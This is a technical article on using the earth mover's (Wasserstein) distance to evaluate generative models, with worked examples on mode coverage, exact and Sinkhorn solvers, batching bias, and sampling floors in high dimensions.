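# Earth mover's distance for evaluating generative models: high-dimensional behaviour and mode coverage

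## What the earth mover's distance is and what it is asked to show

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is thought of as one unit of mass spread over a space, the EMD is the least average distance the mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. It is also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, written W1. Machine-learning researchers use it to score generative models by computing the distance between a sample of real data and a sample of the model's output. They take a small value as evidence that the model has learned what the data look like.

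A generative model produces new examples resembling those in a dataset. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, mention Stable Diffusion and DALL-E for images, WaveNet for audio, GPT for text, and scientific simulators that imitate the voltage of a neuron or the formation of galaxies. The statistical premise is that the data came from an unknown probability distribution and that a good model draws from the same one.

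### Why evaluators work from samples

Some models assign a probability to every possible data point, so they can be tested by their average log-likelihood, which measures how probable they make data they have never seen. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) describes implicit models, which don't supply these probabilities and specify only a procedure for generating data, in which random noise is drawn and passed through a deterministic function, usually a neural network. The output has a probability distribution, but computing it requires integrating over all the noise values that lead to a given region of outputs, which is intractable for a deep network. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data, are implicit models, and so are many scientific simulators. These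 models are easy to sample from, so the practical question is how to compare a set of samples with a set of real data points.

Likelihood can mislead even when it is available. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) considers a mixture that takes 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from white noise. Its log-likelihood on any image is at most log 100, or about 4.6, below that of the excellent model. On the 32-by-32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands, so the mixture scores very well even though almost all its samples are noise. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but has poor likelihood on unseen images, and inspecting the samples would not reveal the problem.

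A sample of n points defines an empirical distribution, which gives each point the weight 1/n and only roughly approximates the distribution that produced the points. Evaluators want the population distance, which is the distance between the two underlying distributions, but they can compute only the distance between two empirical ones.

### What capturing the data demands

In a dataset of handwritten digits where all ten digits are equally common, each digit is a mode, meaning a region where the data distribution concentrates. A model that has captured this distribution generates legible digits, with each of the ten appearing about a tenth of the time.

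Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, use "fidelity" for realism and "diversity" for coverage, and sketch how each can fail alone. In their hypothetical examples, one model covers every real point but scatters many samples far from any real data, while another keeps all its samples close to real data but leaves many real points with no sample nearby. Mode proportions need a separate check, because a model can reach every mode but sample some far too rarely. This check is simple for artificial data with known clusters. *How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) assigns each generated sample to the nearest cluster centre and records the fraction that lands in each, alongside W1.

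Mode dropping and mode collapse are two failures of diversity that are easy to confuse. In mode dropping, the model generates too few samples, or none, from some modes. In mode collapse, it replaces the variety within or between modes with a few near-identical outputs. A digit model that never draws a 7 has dropped a mode, even if it draws the other nine digits in every style of handwriting. A model that draws all ten digits, but always draws each one with the same strokes, has collapsed without dropping a mode.

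Papers define "mode collapse" differently, so comparing reports of it requires checking each definition. In *Evaluating Generative Models for Tabular Data* (2025), it means learning only one or a few of the real modes, which is an extreme form of mode dropping. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), it means a loss of variance inside the modes. In *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a set of coverage scores, dropping means too few generated samples in a region that the model does reach, and collapse means too many. A mode that the model misses altogether lowers a separate coverage score and does not count towards the dropping score.

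A model can drop a mode gradually or all at once. *Position* (2025), a critique of current metrics, tests both cases on a mixture of ten clusters. In the first, the weights of nine clusters shrink together until only one cluster remains. In the second, whole clusters disappear one after another. Gradual dropping is harder to spot by eye because samples from every cluster keep appearing until near the end. A model's total mass is fixed, so in both cases the mass missing from some modes becomes a surplus elsewhere, and the EMD is the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to move it back.

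### Transport plans

Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, explain the name by analogy. One distribution is earth spread over a space, the other is a set of holes in the same space, and the EMD is the least work needed to fill the holes, where one unit of work moves one unit of earth by one unit of distance.

Making this exact takes two ingredients. The ground distance d(x, y) is the distance between two individual points. The transport plan states how much mass goes from each point of one sample to each point of the other. Suppose there are n real points x₁, …, xₙ, each of weight 1/n, and m generated points y₁, …, yₘ, each of weight 1/m. A plan is then a table of non-negative numbers γᵢⱼ, the mass that travels between xᵢ and yⱼ. Each row must add up to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so that all the mass leaves and all of it arrives.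 The definition is

EMD = the minimum, over all plans γ, of Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ).

For continuous distributions, the table becomes a joint distribution of x and y whose marginals are the real and generated distributions, and the sum becomes the average of d(x, y) under that joint distribution. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, point out that because the distance is defined as a minimum, any valid plan gives an upper bound on it. They also note that it is a proper distance, meaning that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

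The earth mover's distance depends heavily on the ground distance. Euclidean distance between raw pixels is a poor choice for images. Theis and colleagues found that shifting CIFAR-10 images by two pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, was enough to change an image's nearest neighbour in the training set. Evaluators therefore usually measure distances between the feature vectors that a pretrained network assigns to the images. In some of their experiments, Rubner and colleagues changed the ground distance to 1 − exp(−α‖x − y‖), which levels off at 1, so a few very different colours cannot dominate the total.

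### Matching and sorting

When both samples have n points, the plan simplifies to a one-to-one matching. The possible plans form a convex set and the cost is linear in the plan, so some corner of the set attains the minimum. With equal weights, the corners are exactly the matchings that send each point whole to a single partner. Writing σ for such a matching,

EMD = the minimum, over all matchings σ, of (1/n) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, y_σ(i)).

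Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, calls this the optimal assignment problem. There are n! matchings, more than two quintillion for 20 points, so practical solvers do not enumerate them.

In one dimension, the optimal matching between two samples of equal size pairs their values in sorted order, the smallest with the smallest, then the second smallest with the second smallest. The EMD is the average distance between the paired values. Sorted order is optimal because if two pairs cross, with the smaller x matched to the larger y, uncrossing them never increases the total distance, and repeated uncrossing ends at the sorted matching. Equivalently, the EMD is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions F and G, W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt, which also holds for samples of unequal size.

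The sorted matching may not be the only optimal one. In the smallest case of an example that Peyré gives, the points {1, 2} must move to {2, 3}. Shifting both points by one unit gives an average distance of 1, and so does leaving the 2 in place and moving the 1 to 3. The value of the EMD is unique but the plan may not be, which matters when using the plan to identify points the model missed.

The two matchings above no longer tie under the variant W2, which uses squared distance as the cost and takes the square root of the least average cost. They cost 1 and √2. Because squaring penalises long moves, W2 is never smaller than W1 on the same data and responds more to a few distant points. W2 also has a closed formula for two Gaussian distributions. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), probably the most widely used score for image generators, is computed with that formula. It fits one Gaussian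 to the features of the real images and another to the features of the generated ones, then takes the squared W2 between them. FID therefore depends only on the mean and covariance of each set of features.

### The dual form

The EMD has a second description that involves no transport. Choose a function f that assigns a number to every point and has slope at most 1, meaning that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than d(x, y). Average f over the real points, average it over the generated points, and subtract. The EMD is the largest difference that any such function can produce:

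The earth mover's distance (EMD) between real and generated points is the maximum, over all functions f with slope at most 1, of the mean of f over the real points minus the mean of f over the generated points.

Half of this is easy to check. For any plan, the difference in means equals the sum of γᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(yⱼ)), and each bracket is at most d(xᵢ, yⱼ), so the difference in means is at most the plan's cost. The harder half is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which shows that the best function reaches the minimum cost over all plans. The dual form is useful even for small hand calculations, because any plan gives an upper bound on the distance and any allowed function gives a lower bound, and if the two agree then both are optimal. W2 also has a dual, but it uses a pair of functions with φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ d(x, y)² and gives the square of W2.

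### Three points worked through

Let the real points be {0, 1, 10} and the generated points {0, 1, 1}. The model has reproduced 0 and 1, produced 1 a second time, and missed 10. In sorted order, 0 pairs with 0, 1 with 1, and 10 with 1. The gaps are 0, 0 and 9, so the EMD is 9/3 = 3. All of this distance comes from the missed point, because a third of the mass has to travel 9 units to reach it.

The dual form confirms the answer. With f(x) = x, the real mean is 11/3 and the generated mean is 2/3, a difference of 3. The function f(x) = max(0, x − 1) also gives 3, and it is more informative because it is zero at every generated point and rises only toward the place the model missed.

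Unlike the EMD, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure behind likelihood training, does not depend on the distances between points. It averages log(p/q) over the real points, where p is a point's probability in the real sample and q is its probability in the generated one. At 10, p is 1/3 and q is 0, so the divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite if the missing point were at 1.001 or a million, because the formula contains only probabilities. It would still be infinite for a model that generated {0, 1, 9.99}, although the EMD would be about 0.003. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, stays finite but does not depend on distance either.

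| Missing real point at | EMD | W2 | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | infinite |
| 10 | 3 | 5.20 | 0.33 | infinite |
| 100 | 33 | 57.2 | 0.33 | infinite |

The same problem arises beyond tiny samples. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) takes a uniform distribution on a vertical line segment in the plane and shifts it sideways by θ. The EMD between the original and the shifted copy is |θ|, so it shrinks smoothly as the two get closer, whereas the KL divergence is infinite for every nonzero θ. This matters if, as Arjovsky and colleagues suppose, real images occupy only a low-dimensional slice of the space of all pixel values, because the slice a model generates will then almost never overlap with the real one.

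Practitioners choose the distance for this reason. *DiffSyn* (2025), which applies a diffusion model to planning the synthesis of materials, uses a Wasserstein distance instead of the KL divergence, on the grounds that it stays finite without overlap and that better coverage of tails and secondary modes lowers it. The second argument calls for some caution, because the table shows that losing the same third of the data gives a distance of 33 when that third lies far away and 0.33 when it lies nearby, and a nearby mode can matter just as much to the user.

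A score of 3 also does not show how the model failed. Generated points at {3, 4, 13} score 3 as well, though every mode is present in the right proportion and only shifted. So does the original example with the roles swapped. If the real points are {0, 1, 1} and the generated ones are {0, 1, 10}, the model has covered everything and produced one outlier. Vashist and colleagues make this criticism of symmetric scores in general, and *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) gives it as the reason evaluation has moved towards reporting fidelity and coverage separately. With so few points, the missing mode in the original example could also be due to chance. A perfect model, drawing 0, 1 and 10 with equal probability, would miss the 10 in three draws about 30% of the time.

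### Where the distance came from

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, asking how best to move a pile of earth into a pit of equal volume but different shape. Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942 while thinking about how to allocate resources, and the work helped lead him to linear programming and a share of the 1975 Nobel prize. He published a duality result with Rubinstein in 1958. Panaretos and Zemel, who trace this history, credit the spread of the name "Wasserstein" to a 1970 paper by Dobrushin that referred to earlier work by Wasserstein. In computer vision, Peleg, Werman and Rom compared grey-scale images in 1989 by treating each pixel as a stack of pebbles and matching the pebbles of one image to those of the other. Stolfi suggested the name "earth mover's distance" in 1994, and Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (1998) brought it into print in *A Metric for Distributions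 with Applications to Image Databases*. Their longer 2000 paper searched 20,000 photographs, summarising each by about nine clusters of colour in a three-dimensional colour space. Evaluating generative models now involves far larger problems, with thousands of points and often hundreds of coordinates.

Montavon, Müller and Cuturi trained an older kind of generative network with a Wasserstein distance in 2016, but the Wasserstein GAN of 2017 made the idea popular. Arjovsky and colleagues trained their generator to reduce the EMD in its dual form, with a second network as f. That network recovers the distance only up to an unknown factor that depends on its architecture, so they did not present the result as a way to compare models. They thought that new algorithms for computing Wasserstein distances might lead to one.

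## Computing the distance between two sets of samples

To compute the EMD between n real points and n generated points, usually feature vectors, an evaluator first measures the ground distance between every real point and every generated one. These distances form an n × n matrix. A solver then finds the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance, and the EMD is the average of the n matched distances. For W2, the evaluator squares the distances before matching and takes the square root of the average.

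If the samples have different sizes, the table is rectangular and the solver has to split mass between partners, which makes the problem a general linear program. When one size is a multiple of the other, repeating the points in the smaller sample turns the problem back into a matching and leaves the EMD unchanged. For example, with 10,000 real points and 2,000 generated ones, each generated point is listed five times.

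With 10,000 points in each set and 2,048 numbers per point, filling the table takes about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) finishes in seconds. Matching rows to columns is harder because each column can be used only once, so the rows can't be matched independently.

### A 3-by-3 matching by hand

Take three real points in the plane, (0, 0), (6, 0) and (6, 8), and three generated points, (3, 4), (0, 8) and (12, 0). The ground distances are:

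| Real point | to (3, 4) | to (0, 8) | to (12, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| (6, 0) | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 6 | 10 |

All three real points have (3, 4) as their nearest generated point, but only one of them can be matched with it. Matching the closest available pair at each step can miss the smallest total distance. For example, if (6, 0) is matched with (3, 4) first, at a distance of 5, the closest remaining pair is (6, 8) and (0, 8), at a distance of 6. That leaves (0, 0) matched with (12, 0), at a distance of 12, for a total of 23. The six possible matchings have totals of 17, 19, 23, 23, 25 and 27. The best one pairs (0, 0) with (3, 4), (6, 0) with (12, 0), and (6, 8) with (0, 8), so the EMD, the mean distance per pair, is 17/3, or about 5.67.

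There is a way to find this answer, and prove it, without listing the alternatives. Every matching uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting 5 from every entry of a row lowers the total of every matching by 5 and doesn't change which is best. The same goes for columns. Subtracting 5 from each row, then 1 from the second column and 1 from the third, leaves:

| Real point | to (3, 4) | to (0, 8) | to (12, 0) |
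|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| (6, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The reduced table has no negative entries, so no matching on it can total less than zero. The matching above uses only zero entries, so it is optimal. Its cost in the original table is the sum of the subtracted amounts, 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17. These amounts are a solution of the dual problem.

### Exact solvers

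The Hungarian method, which Kuhn published in 1955, automates this subtraction. In a larger table, the first zeros rarely contain a complete matching, so the method adjusts the subtracted amounts just enough to create a new zero and uses it to extend the matching by one pair. Each extension takes on the order of n² operations, and a complete matching has n pairs, which gives the n³ running time that Bischoff and colleagues quote.

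The network simplex method treats the problem as shipping goods from real points to generated ones. It starts from any valid plan that uses few routes and uses those routes to work out a price for the goods at every point. It then looks for an unused route that costs less than the difference in price between its two ends. It sends as much as it can along that route, reducing the amount on some of the others until one of them is empty. It repeats these steps until no such unused route is left. The method also works when the two samples have different sizes.

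Halmos, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Refinement*, give the time for both methods as n³ log n. Ignoring the log factor, ten times as many points take about a thousand times as long. At that rate, a machine that needs one second for 2,000 points would need about two minutes for 10,000 and 35 hours for 100,000. These are worst-case estimates, and real runs are often faster, but the general trend holds.

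Memory grows more slowly, as n². At 4 bytes per distance, the table alone needs:

| Points per side | Entries | Memory | Cubic time, relative to 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 million | 16 MB | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.4 GB | 125 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 40 GB | 125,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 4 TB | 125 million |

A large GPU can hold the 40 GB table, so time limits exact methods more than memory does. In the experiments of Halmos and colleagues, a general-purpose linear programming solver could handle only 512 points per set, which already gives 262,144 unknowns. Solvers built for transport problems can handle more. Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, used the Python Optimal Transport library to compute exact W1 between 2,000 generated and 2,000 reference points in two dimensions.

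In one dimension, sorting the samples is enough to compute the distance, without a table of pairwise distances. Sliced distances use this by projecting the data onto many lines.

### Entropic regularisation

For larger samples most people give up exactness and use a method that Marco Cuturi introduced in 2013. It changes the objective. Writing C for the table of ground distances and γ for the transport plan, the solver now minimises

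Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε H(γ), where H(γ) = −Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ.

H is the entropy of the plan. It is small when each point sends its mass to a single partner and large when each point spreads its mass over many. The regularisation strength ε sets the trade-off between a shorter distance and a more spread-out plan.

The benefit is that the solution has a simple form. The best plan is γᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ, with one unknown factor u for each row and one unknown factor v for each column. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors by alternating two corrections:

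1. Replace each distance by exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), so that nearby pairs get large entries and distant pairs get tiny ones.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it add up to 1/n.
3. Multiply each column by whatever factor makes it add up to 1/n. This slightly spoils the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until rows and columns both add up, to within a chosen tolerance.

Every step is a pass over the table, which suits GPUs well. A GPU that reads memory at 2 TB per second can read a 40 GB table in 0.02 seconds, so 200 rounds of two passes would take about 8 seconds. The solver can also avoid storing the table by recomputing each entry from the two points when it needs it. It then stores only the points and the two lists of factors, but does more arithmetic in every round.

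However, the number of rounds rises as ε falls. Genans and Wintenberger (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, give the total work as n²/δ² for an answer within δ of the unregularised cost, and n²/δ for more recent variants. Halving the error therefore takes two to four times the work. According to Halmos and colleagues, if ε starts large and is lowered in stages, the work grows only with log(1/ε).

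### How the strength changes the answer

The 3-by-3 example is small enough to show what ε does. Running Sinkhorn's algorithm on it until the rows and columns add up gives these results, where the cost is the average distance under the regularised plan:

| ε | Average transport cost | Share of (0, 0)'s mass sent to its true partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.67 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5.98 | 69% |
| 5 | 6.94 | 40% |
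| unlimited | 7.44 | 33% |

At ε = 0.1 the result agrees with the exact EMD to two decimals. At ε = 5 it is 22% too high for the same data and model. As ε grows without limit, the plan approaches one that splits each point's mass equally among all partners, and the cost approaches the plain average of the nine distances in the table.

The mean distance under a fully converged regularised plan exceeds the EMD by at most ε log n. The regularised plan does at least as well as the exact matching on the regularised objective, so its extra distance is at most ε times its extra entropy. A matching of n points has entropy log n, and no plan can have more than 2 log n, so the extra entropy is at most log n. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.46. An excess of that size is negligible if the EMD is 50, but larger than the EMD itself if the EMD is 0.3.

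Regularisation spreads out the transport plan before it changes the cost much. Halmos and colleagues aligned two sets of 1,024 points and counted the entries above 10⁻⁸ in each plan. A one-to-one matching has 1,024 such entries. The plans from Sinkhorn's algorithm had between 624,733 and 678,720, roughly 60% to 65% of the table, although their costs were close to those of the matching. So a regularised run may be good enough for the score but a poor guide to which real points the model has missed.

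### Why two Sinkhorn scores may not be comparable

If one paper uses ε = 1 and another uses ε = 5, the table above gives scores of 5.98 and 6.94 for the same two sets of points. A reader comparing the papers would see a 16% difference between models where none exists. Scores may not be comparable even when both papers use the same ε, because ε is measured in the units of the cost. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 also multiplies the true EMD by 10, but the same ε then blurs the plan far less. Some software divides the cost table by its mean or largest entry before solving, which also changes how much a given ε blurs the plan.

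Papers also differ in which value they report after solving. At ε = 1, the plan in the example moves mass an average distance of 5.98. Reporting the whole objective, including the entropy term, gives a different value, which depends on which of two conventions is used for that term. Halmos and colleagues use an entropy with an extra constant, which gives 3.31. Genans and Wintenberger penalise the plan's KL divergence from the plan that spreads mass evenly, which gives 6.50. The plan is identical in all three cases, but the reported value can be above the true EMD or, as with 3.31, well below it.

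A regularised score is also not zero for two identical sets of points. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half the regularised score between each set and itself.

Papers also differ in whether they take the square root. *Sharpen Your Flow* (Gupta, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports W2 squared, with values around 0.02 on two-dimensional data, whereas Wang and Yu report W2 itself. A squared score of 0.020 corresponds to a W2 of 0.14. Sinkhorn scores are comparable only if papers state at least the ground distance and any rescaling of it, ε, the sample sizes, the quantity reported and the stopping rule.

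### Stopping too early

The stopping rule deserves more attention than it gets, because stopping early can hide the mode coverage errors that the evaluator is looking for.

Suppose two tight modes lie 8 units apart. Half the real points lie in each, but the model puts three quarters of its samples in one and a quarter in the other. A quarter of the mass has to cross a squared distance of 64, so the true squared W2 is 16 and W2 is 4. If Sinkhorn's algorithm is run on the squared distances with ε = 0.05, the entries of the starting table that link the two modes are exp(−64/0.05) = exp(−1280), which is effectively zero. The row and column factors have to grow until they cancel that number, and in this example each round multiplies the relevant ratio by only 3. Since 3 to the power 1,165 is about exp(1280), mass begins to cross between the modes only after about 1,165 rounds.

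A run that stops at 200 rounds moves almost no mass between the modes. Its reported cost comes from small moves within each mode, so W2 looks close to zero when it should be 4. The failure shows up in the row or column sums, which still don't equal 1/n, so the result isn't a valid transport plan and its cost doesn't bound the true cost. Checking the sums takes one more pass over the table.

Wang and Yu's higher-dimensional scores may be a case of this. They estimated W2 from 2,000 samples a side with ε = 0.05 and at most 200 rounds. Their 16-dimensional benchmark has two modes 8 units apart, holding two thirds and one third of the mass, and one of their models scores a W2 of 0.281. The square of that score is 0.079, which is only enough to move about 0.1% of the mass from one mode to the other. But they also report a KL divergence of 0.086 between the model's mode weights and the true ones,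 which means more than a tenth of the mass is in the wrong mode. The true W2 should then be above 2. Either the algorithm stopped before any mass crossed between the modes or the software rescaled the distances, so 0.281 is not the W2 between those samples in the original units.

### Why small batches do not average to the full distance

Another shortcut is to split both samples into small batches, compute the exact EMD for each pair of batches, and average the results. Solving a hundred problems with 100 points each takes far less computation than solving one with 10,000. The average generally overestimates the EMD of the full samples and never underestimates it.

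This is because the batch matchings together pair every real point with a generated one, so they form a valid matching of the full sets, and its average distance is the average of the batch scores. The true EMD is the smallest average distance over all matchings, including the many that pair points from different batches, so it can't be larger than the average of the batch scores.

Averaging the EMD over small batches can rank a collapsed model above a perfect one. Suppose the real points are {0, 5, 10} and a perfect model generates {0, 5, 10}, so the EMD is 0. With batches of one point, the score is the distance between a random real point and a random generated one, which averages 40/9, or 4.44. A collapsed model that generates 5 every time has an EMD of 10/3, or 3.33, and gets the same score with batches of one. Batches of one give the same number as Sinkhorn's algorithm with unlimited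 ε, because both reduce to the average of the whole distance table.

Larger batches reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose real and generated data both have two tight modes of equal weight, a distance D apart. In batches of m points, chance puts slightly different numbers of real and generated points in each mode, and the surplus has to be moved to the other mode. The resulting earth mover's distance averages about 0.56 D/√m, which is 0.056 D for m = 100 and 0.0056 D for the full 10,000 points. Averaging over more batches of 100 makes the 0.056 D more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to 0.0056 D.

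Halmos and colleagues raise the same objection to matching in batches when the goal is to train a model, since each batch represents the whole poorly. For example, researchers often train flow models, which gradually turn noise into data, on noise and data points paired within batches of about 256. *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* (2025) tested batches 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, or hundreds of thousands to a few million points. The models improved greatly on both synthetic data and images, provided ε stayed low. This evidence concerns training rather than scoring, but both depend on how well a batch matching approximates the full one.

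### What recent solvers can reach

*On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings* splits its computations across several GPUs, sometimes on several machines. Sinkhorn's algorithm suits this because the GPUs can each compute part of a row sum, and the parts can then be added together.

Hierarchical refinement, the method of Halmos and colleagues, avoids building the full table by repeatedly splitting the points into smaller groups. It first splits the real points and the generated points into two equal halves each, choosing both splits together to minimise the cost of moving each real half onto its generated half. They show that if the solver finds the best such split, every point lands in the same half as its partner in the optimal matching. Each pair of halves then becomes a separate problem, which the method splits again. A million points need about 20 levels of splitting before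 every group holds one pair. Memory grows in proportion to n, and time in proportion to n log n, though with a large constant.

The guarantee depends on finding the best split each time, but the solver for that step may return a worse one. The method also needs equally large samples, and for the unsquared distances of the EMD it approximates the distance table. The output is still a one-to-one matching, so averaging its n true distances gives a valid upper bound on the sample EMD.

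In tests on two-dimensional data, the method matched two sets of 1,048,576 points each, while the implementation of Sinkhorn's algorithm used for comparison stopped at 16,384 per set. Sinkhorn's algorithm can handle larger sets, since a table for 16,384 points per set takes only about 1 GB, and other groups have gone higher.

The tests on mouse embryo cells are closer to model evaluation, with each cell described by 60 numbers and plain Euclidean distance as the cost. On the two smallest pairs of embryo stages, hierarchical refinement reached costs of 21.81 and 14.81, against 21.91 and 14.89 for Sinkhorn's algorithm. An approximation that needs less computation, and forces all mass through 40 shared clusters, reached 23.14 and 16.09. Lower is better because every valid plan costs at least as much as the EMD. Hierarchical refinement and Sinkhorn's algorithm agreed to within about 0.6%, while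 the 40-cluster approximation was 6% to 9% above hierarchical refinement. Hierarchical refinement could also run on the later stages, which have up to 121,767 cells, but Sinkhorn's algorithm could not.

Most evaluations use far fewer samples than these limits allow. Wang and Yu's 2,000 points a side need a 16 MB table. Sanokowski, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers*, computed Sinkhorn distances on 2,000 samples for a 10-dimensional target, 16,000 for two 50-dimensional mixtures, and 100,000 for a 5-dimensional target. In describing the metric, they give the software and the sample sizes but not ε. At 2,000 points there is little reason to regularise, because an exact solver can handle the problem and its result doesn't depend on a regularisation strength or a stopping rule. Evaluators who still want to avoid the table can train a critic network,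 as the Wasserstein GAN does, but this estimates the distance only up to an unknown scale factor.

Faster solvers allow larger samples, but the sample EMD still differs from the population distance. Genans and Wintenberger complain that practitioners often solve to very high precision as though the sampling error were negligible. An experiment in *Hierarchical Refinement* gives an idea of how large that error can be. Halmos and colleagues represented 1.281 million ImageNet photographs by 2,048 features each and split them at random into two halves of about 640,000. A full distance table would have needed 1.6 TB. Their method found a matching with a transport cost of 18.97, compared with 24.12 for the 40-cluster approximation. Both halves were photographs from the same collection, so the population distance between them was zero.

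## Why two samples from the same distribution are far apart

An exact solver might have returned less than 18.97 for the two halves of ImageNet, but not zero. The average EMD between two independent samples of the same distribution is positive unless the distribution puts all its mass on a single point. This average is the sampling floor, and a perfect generative model scores about the same.

Even a perfect model can have a high average EMD. In the three-point example from the first section, the model that missed the 10 scored 3. Suppose instead that the model is perfect, producing 0, 1 and 10 equally often, and an evaluator compares three of its draws with three fresh real draws. Either sample may repeat one value and miss another. The EMD averages 2.91 over all possible draws, so with three points in each sample, a score of 3 is no evidence against the model.

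Hung (2026) proves the general claim in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, a paper for political scientists who use the EMD to compare the opinions of voters and politicians. The EMD is never negative, and it is zero only when the two empirical distributions coincide, so its average is positive whenever the samples have some chance of differing. Two samples from a continuous distribution almost surely share no points, so they almost surely differ. The difference between two sample means, by contrast, is positive on some runs and negative on others, and it averages to zero.

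The dual form also shows this. For a function f chosen in advance, the difference between its means on the two samples would be zero on average. But the dual form maximises over f after the samples are drawn, so the resulting f happens to be high at the real points and low at the generated ones.

### What sample size does in the simplest case

For two tight modes one unit apart, Hung gives the floor as approximately

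√(2/π) · √(θ(1 − θ)(1/n + 1/m)),

where θ is the share of the mass in one mode, n is the number of real points and m is the number of generated ones. With θ = 1/2 and 100 points on each side, this is 0.056, the same value that batches of 100 gave in the previous section. Increasing the real sample to 10,000 only lowers it to 0.040, because the 1/m term is still there. A large reference set does not make up for a small generated sample.

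The EMD between two samples of n points varies little from run to run. Replacing one point changes it by at most 1/n of the diameter of the data, so the standard deviation between runs is at most about 0.7/√n of the diameter. That is 0.7% for samples of 10,000 points, in any number of dimensions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves a similar result for the distance between a sample and its own distribution. Repeating the measurement with fresh samples will therefore give nearly the same number each time, but that number can be far above the distance between the distributions themselves, so narrow error bars do not show that a score is accurate.

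### How fast the floor falls

Theorists usually study the distance from one sample to the distribution that produced it. The floor between two samples of equal size is at least that distance on average, and at most twice it, so both shrink at the same rate. Park, Moon and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss*, give the rates for distributions on the unit cube. The last two columns of this table follow from them by arithmetic:

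| Dimension d | Floor shrinks like | Samples needed to halve it | Drop from ten times the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 68% |
| 2 | (log n / n)^(1/2) | slightly more than 4 times | about 64% |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 54% |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 20 | n^(−1/20) | 1,048,576 times | 11% |

In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the expected distance between two samples of n points from the same distribution shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many points. In 20 dimensions, an evaluator with 10,000 points would need about 10 billion to halve the distance.

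### Counting balls

The n^(−1/d) rate comes from the fact that small balls fill very little of a high-dimensional space. Suppose that the data fill the unit cube evenly, and draw a ball of radius r around each of the n sample points. A ball of radius r has volume v r^d, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the balls together cover at most n v r^d of the cube. Choose r to make this equal to one half. At least half of the mass then lies farther than r from every sample point. Any transport plan has to move that mass at least r, so the distance from the distribution to the sample is at least r/2, with

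r = (2vn)^(−1/d).

For a given dimension v is a constant, which leaves n^(−1/d).

Weed and Bach prove their version of the bound for any n points, including a regular grid or optimally placed points, so the argument does not depend on random sampling. It depends on the number of balls of diameter ε needed to cover the space, which grows like (1/ε)^d. With only n balls, ε cannot be much smaller than n^(−1/d).

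### Where the error sits

The ball count shows that the floor cannot fall faster than n^(−1/d). Adding up the sampling error scale by scale, as Weed and Bach do in their upper bound, shows that random samples reach this rate and explains why one and two dimensions are different.

Cut each side of the unit cube in half k times. This gives 2^(kd) cells of side 2^(−k). Each cell should hold n/2^(kd) points, but chance makes the count wrong by about the square root of that. Summed over all the cells, the share of mass in the wrong cell is about √(2^(kd)/n). Moving it to a neighbouring cell means a trip of about 2^(−k), so errors at this scale cost roughly

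2^(k(d/2 − 1)) / √n.

- In one dimension the exponent is negative, so the cost shrinks as the cells get smaller. The coarsest scale dominates, and the total is about 1/√n.
- In two dimensions the exponent is zero. Every scale costs about 1/√n, and there are about log n scales before the cells are down to one point each. This gives (log n)/√n, the bound that Hung quotes from earlier work. The true rate, with the logarithm under the square root, takes a finer argument.
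- In three or more dimensions the cost grows as the cells get smaller. The finest scale dominates, where each cell holds about one point and has side n^(−1/d), and the total is about n^(−1/d).

In one dimension, the floor mostly reflects chance imbalances, such as too many points in the left half of the range, but in 20 dimensions it mostly reflects the gaps between neighbouring points. A generated sample could have the right number of points in every mode and still score close to the floor, because no generated point lands near any real one.

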